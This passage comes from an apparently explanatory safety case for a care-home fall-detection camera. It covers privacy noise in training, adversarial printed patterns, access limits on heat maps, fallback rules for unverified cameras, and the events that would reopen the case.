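Lowering ε from 4 to 2 would protect about 23 more residents in the worst case but cause 400 more missed falls a year. Even an ε of 4 leads to 100 more missed falls a year than ordinary training, and whoever approves the case has to defend that choice. If they cannot, the maker should replace the residents' recordings with staged falls by volunteers who accept the privacy risk, although volunteers may fall differently from frail residents.

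The guarantee also covers the 8-bit model, because the software that chose the rounding used only data from staged falls. The guarantee still depends on correct software, so the maker also attacked the finished 8-bit model. The strongest attack correctly identified 2 of the 500 residents and wrongly flagged 2 of 2,000 outsiders.

### The claim about adversarial inputs

> An attacker who has a full copy of the model and prints a pattern no larger than A4 can make the camera miss at most 15% of falls.

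A carer who wants to hide neglect could hang such a pattern on the wall. The maker assumes the carer has the model, because a surrogate is easy to train and the weights may leak. The maker's testers designed patterns for the exact 8-bit version, printed them and staged 300 falls in ten rooms, by day and at night. The camera missed 33 falls, or 11%, compared with 5% normally. With 300 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, which is still within the claim.

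The camera relies on adversarial training and on a rule that two of five frames classified as a fall are enough to trigger an alarm. This rule makes falls harder to hide than a stricter one would, but it also causes more false alarms. The maker accepts these because a missed fall is worse.

A larger pattern or a blanket that hides the resident could work better. Someone could also hang a towel over the lens, so the camera warns carers when something blocks its view. This warning probably prevents more harm than any defence against carefully designed pixels.

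### The claim about explanations

> Someone who steals a carer's account can see only the last 24 hours of that home's heat maps, which are drawn on outlines that show no faces. The maps do not make carers dismiss more real falls.

A home with 50 of these cameras has about 700 alarms a year, so a stolen account exposes about two maps on an average day. An account that opened every home's archive would expose 139,000 maps from a single year. The maker limits access according to what each person needs:

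| Person | What they may see |
|---|---|
| Carer on duty | the single-pass map, on an outline of the room |
| Investigator | the frames, the occlusion map and the model version, for 90 days, with a log of every viewing |
| Resident or family | a plain explanation and, on request, the resident's own pictures |
| Auditor | exact map values, but only on test cameras with staged falls |

Carers see each map as a 7 × 7 grid with only three levels of shading, which hides the exact values but does not guarantee that the weights stay secret. Each map can carry up to 78 bits of information, and the 576 weights behind it contain 4,608 bits, so 60 maps could in theory be enough to recover them. An attacker would also need the feature maps, which remain inside the TEE, so this protection depends partly on the claim about weights.

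The maker computed the maps on the 8-bit model and ran deletion and insertion tests on them. It then showed carers 500 staged falls with maps and 500 without. They dismissed five with maps and six without. These counts are too small to rule out that maps slightly increase dismissals, so carers must go to the room after every alarm. The map only helps them understand what the camera reacted to.

### When the server cannot verify a camera

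Switching off every unverified camera would be dangerous. The 10,000 cameras correctly report about 52 falls a day, and a mistake in the maker's attestation server could silence them all. But an attacker who controls a camera's software could use it to watch a resident, and could ignore any rule that the camera itself is supposed to enforce. The home's gateway therefore enforces the rules by deciding what each camera may send:

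| State of the camera | What it may still do |
|---|---|
| Passed its check within 24 hours | raise alarms, send maps and receive updates |
| Has no internet connection, but passed its last check | raise alarms inside the home and store encrypted records for up to seven days |
| Failed a check, or has been offline for more than seven days | send short alarm messages only, while carers also visit the room every hour |
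| Shows signs of tampering | nothing; carers unplug it and install a spare |

The hourly visits are necessary because a compromised camera may not send an alert after a fall. The visits take up staff time, so the maker should tell care homes about them before they buy the camera.

### A counter-case

An assessor from outside the developers' department could write a counter-case for the claim "a stranger can watch residents through this camera". The easiest route would be through an administrator's account, like the one the Verkada intruder used. Someone with a similar account at this maker could open pictures from every home. None of the four claims covers this route, so the maker needs another claim about its servers and staff accounts, with evidence such as an outside penetration test and proof that no single employee can open every camera.

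The counter-case might also include the objection that healthy testers staging falls on mats may fall more visibly than an 85-year-old who slides out of bed. The maker cannot refute this with more staged falls of the same kind, so it records the objection as a remaining doubt and asks carers to report every fall the camera misses.

### What would overturn the claims

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers state how long a case is valid and what would invalidate it. For the camera, the following findings would do so:

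| Claim | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|
| Weights | someone recovers a complete layer from 8.64 million recordings or fewer, or reads the weights through a flaw in the TEE |
| Training data | an audit finds an error in the added noise or the calculation of ε, or an attack repeatedly finds more than 27 residents at the stated false-positive rate |
| Adversarial inputs | an A4 pattern makes the camera miss more than 15% of falls in a new test |
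| Explanations | a carer's account opens another home's maps, or a larger trial shows that carers with maps dismiss more real falls |

An attack that exceeded the mathematical limit on training data would point to a mistake in the software or the assumptions.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that a safety case should accompany a system from the start of development until its retirement. ISO/SAE 21434 likewise has makers set triggers, which are criteria for deciding whether new security information is relevant to a product. The camera's maker reopens the case when any of these events occurs:

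- It changes the model, the quantization method, the preprocessing, the runtime or the chip.
- Researchers publish a new attack on the TEE, or a stronger attack on similar models.
- Several cameras disappear together, which breaks the assumption that an attacker has only one.
- Someone gains access to a signing key, a build server or an administrator's account.
- Carers report 33 or more missed falls in a week. The expected number is 19, and chance alone would rarely produce 33.
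- A customer wants to use the camera somewhere new, such as a hospital ward with several beds.
- Twelve months have passed since the last full review.

The maker may have to act before the review is complete. If a new attack could expose pictures, the maker can stop the cameras from sending them and leave the alarms on. If the attack could hide falls, the maker has to tell the care homes the same day so that carers can start hourly visits.
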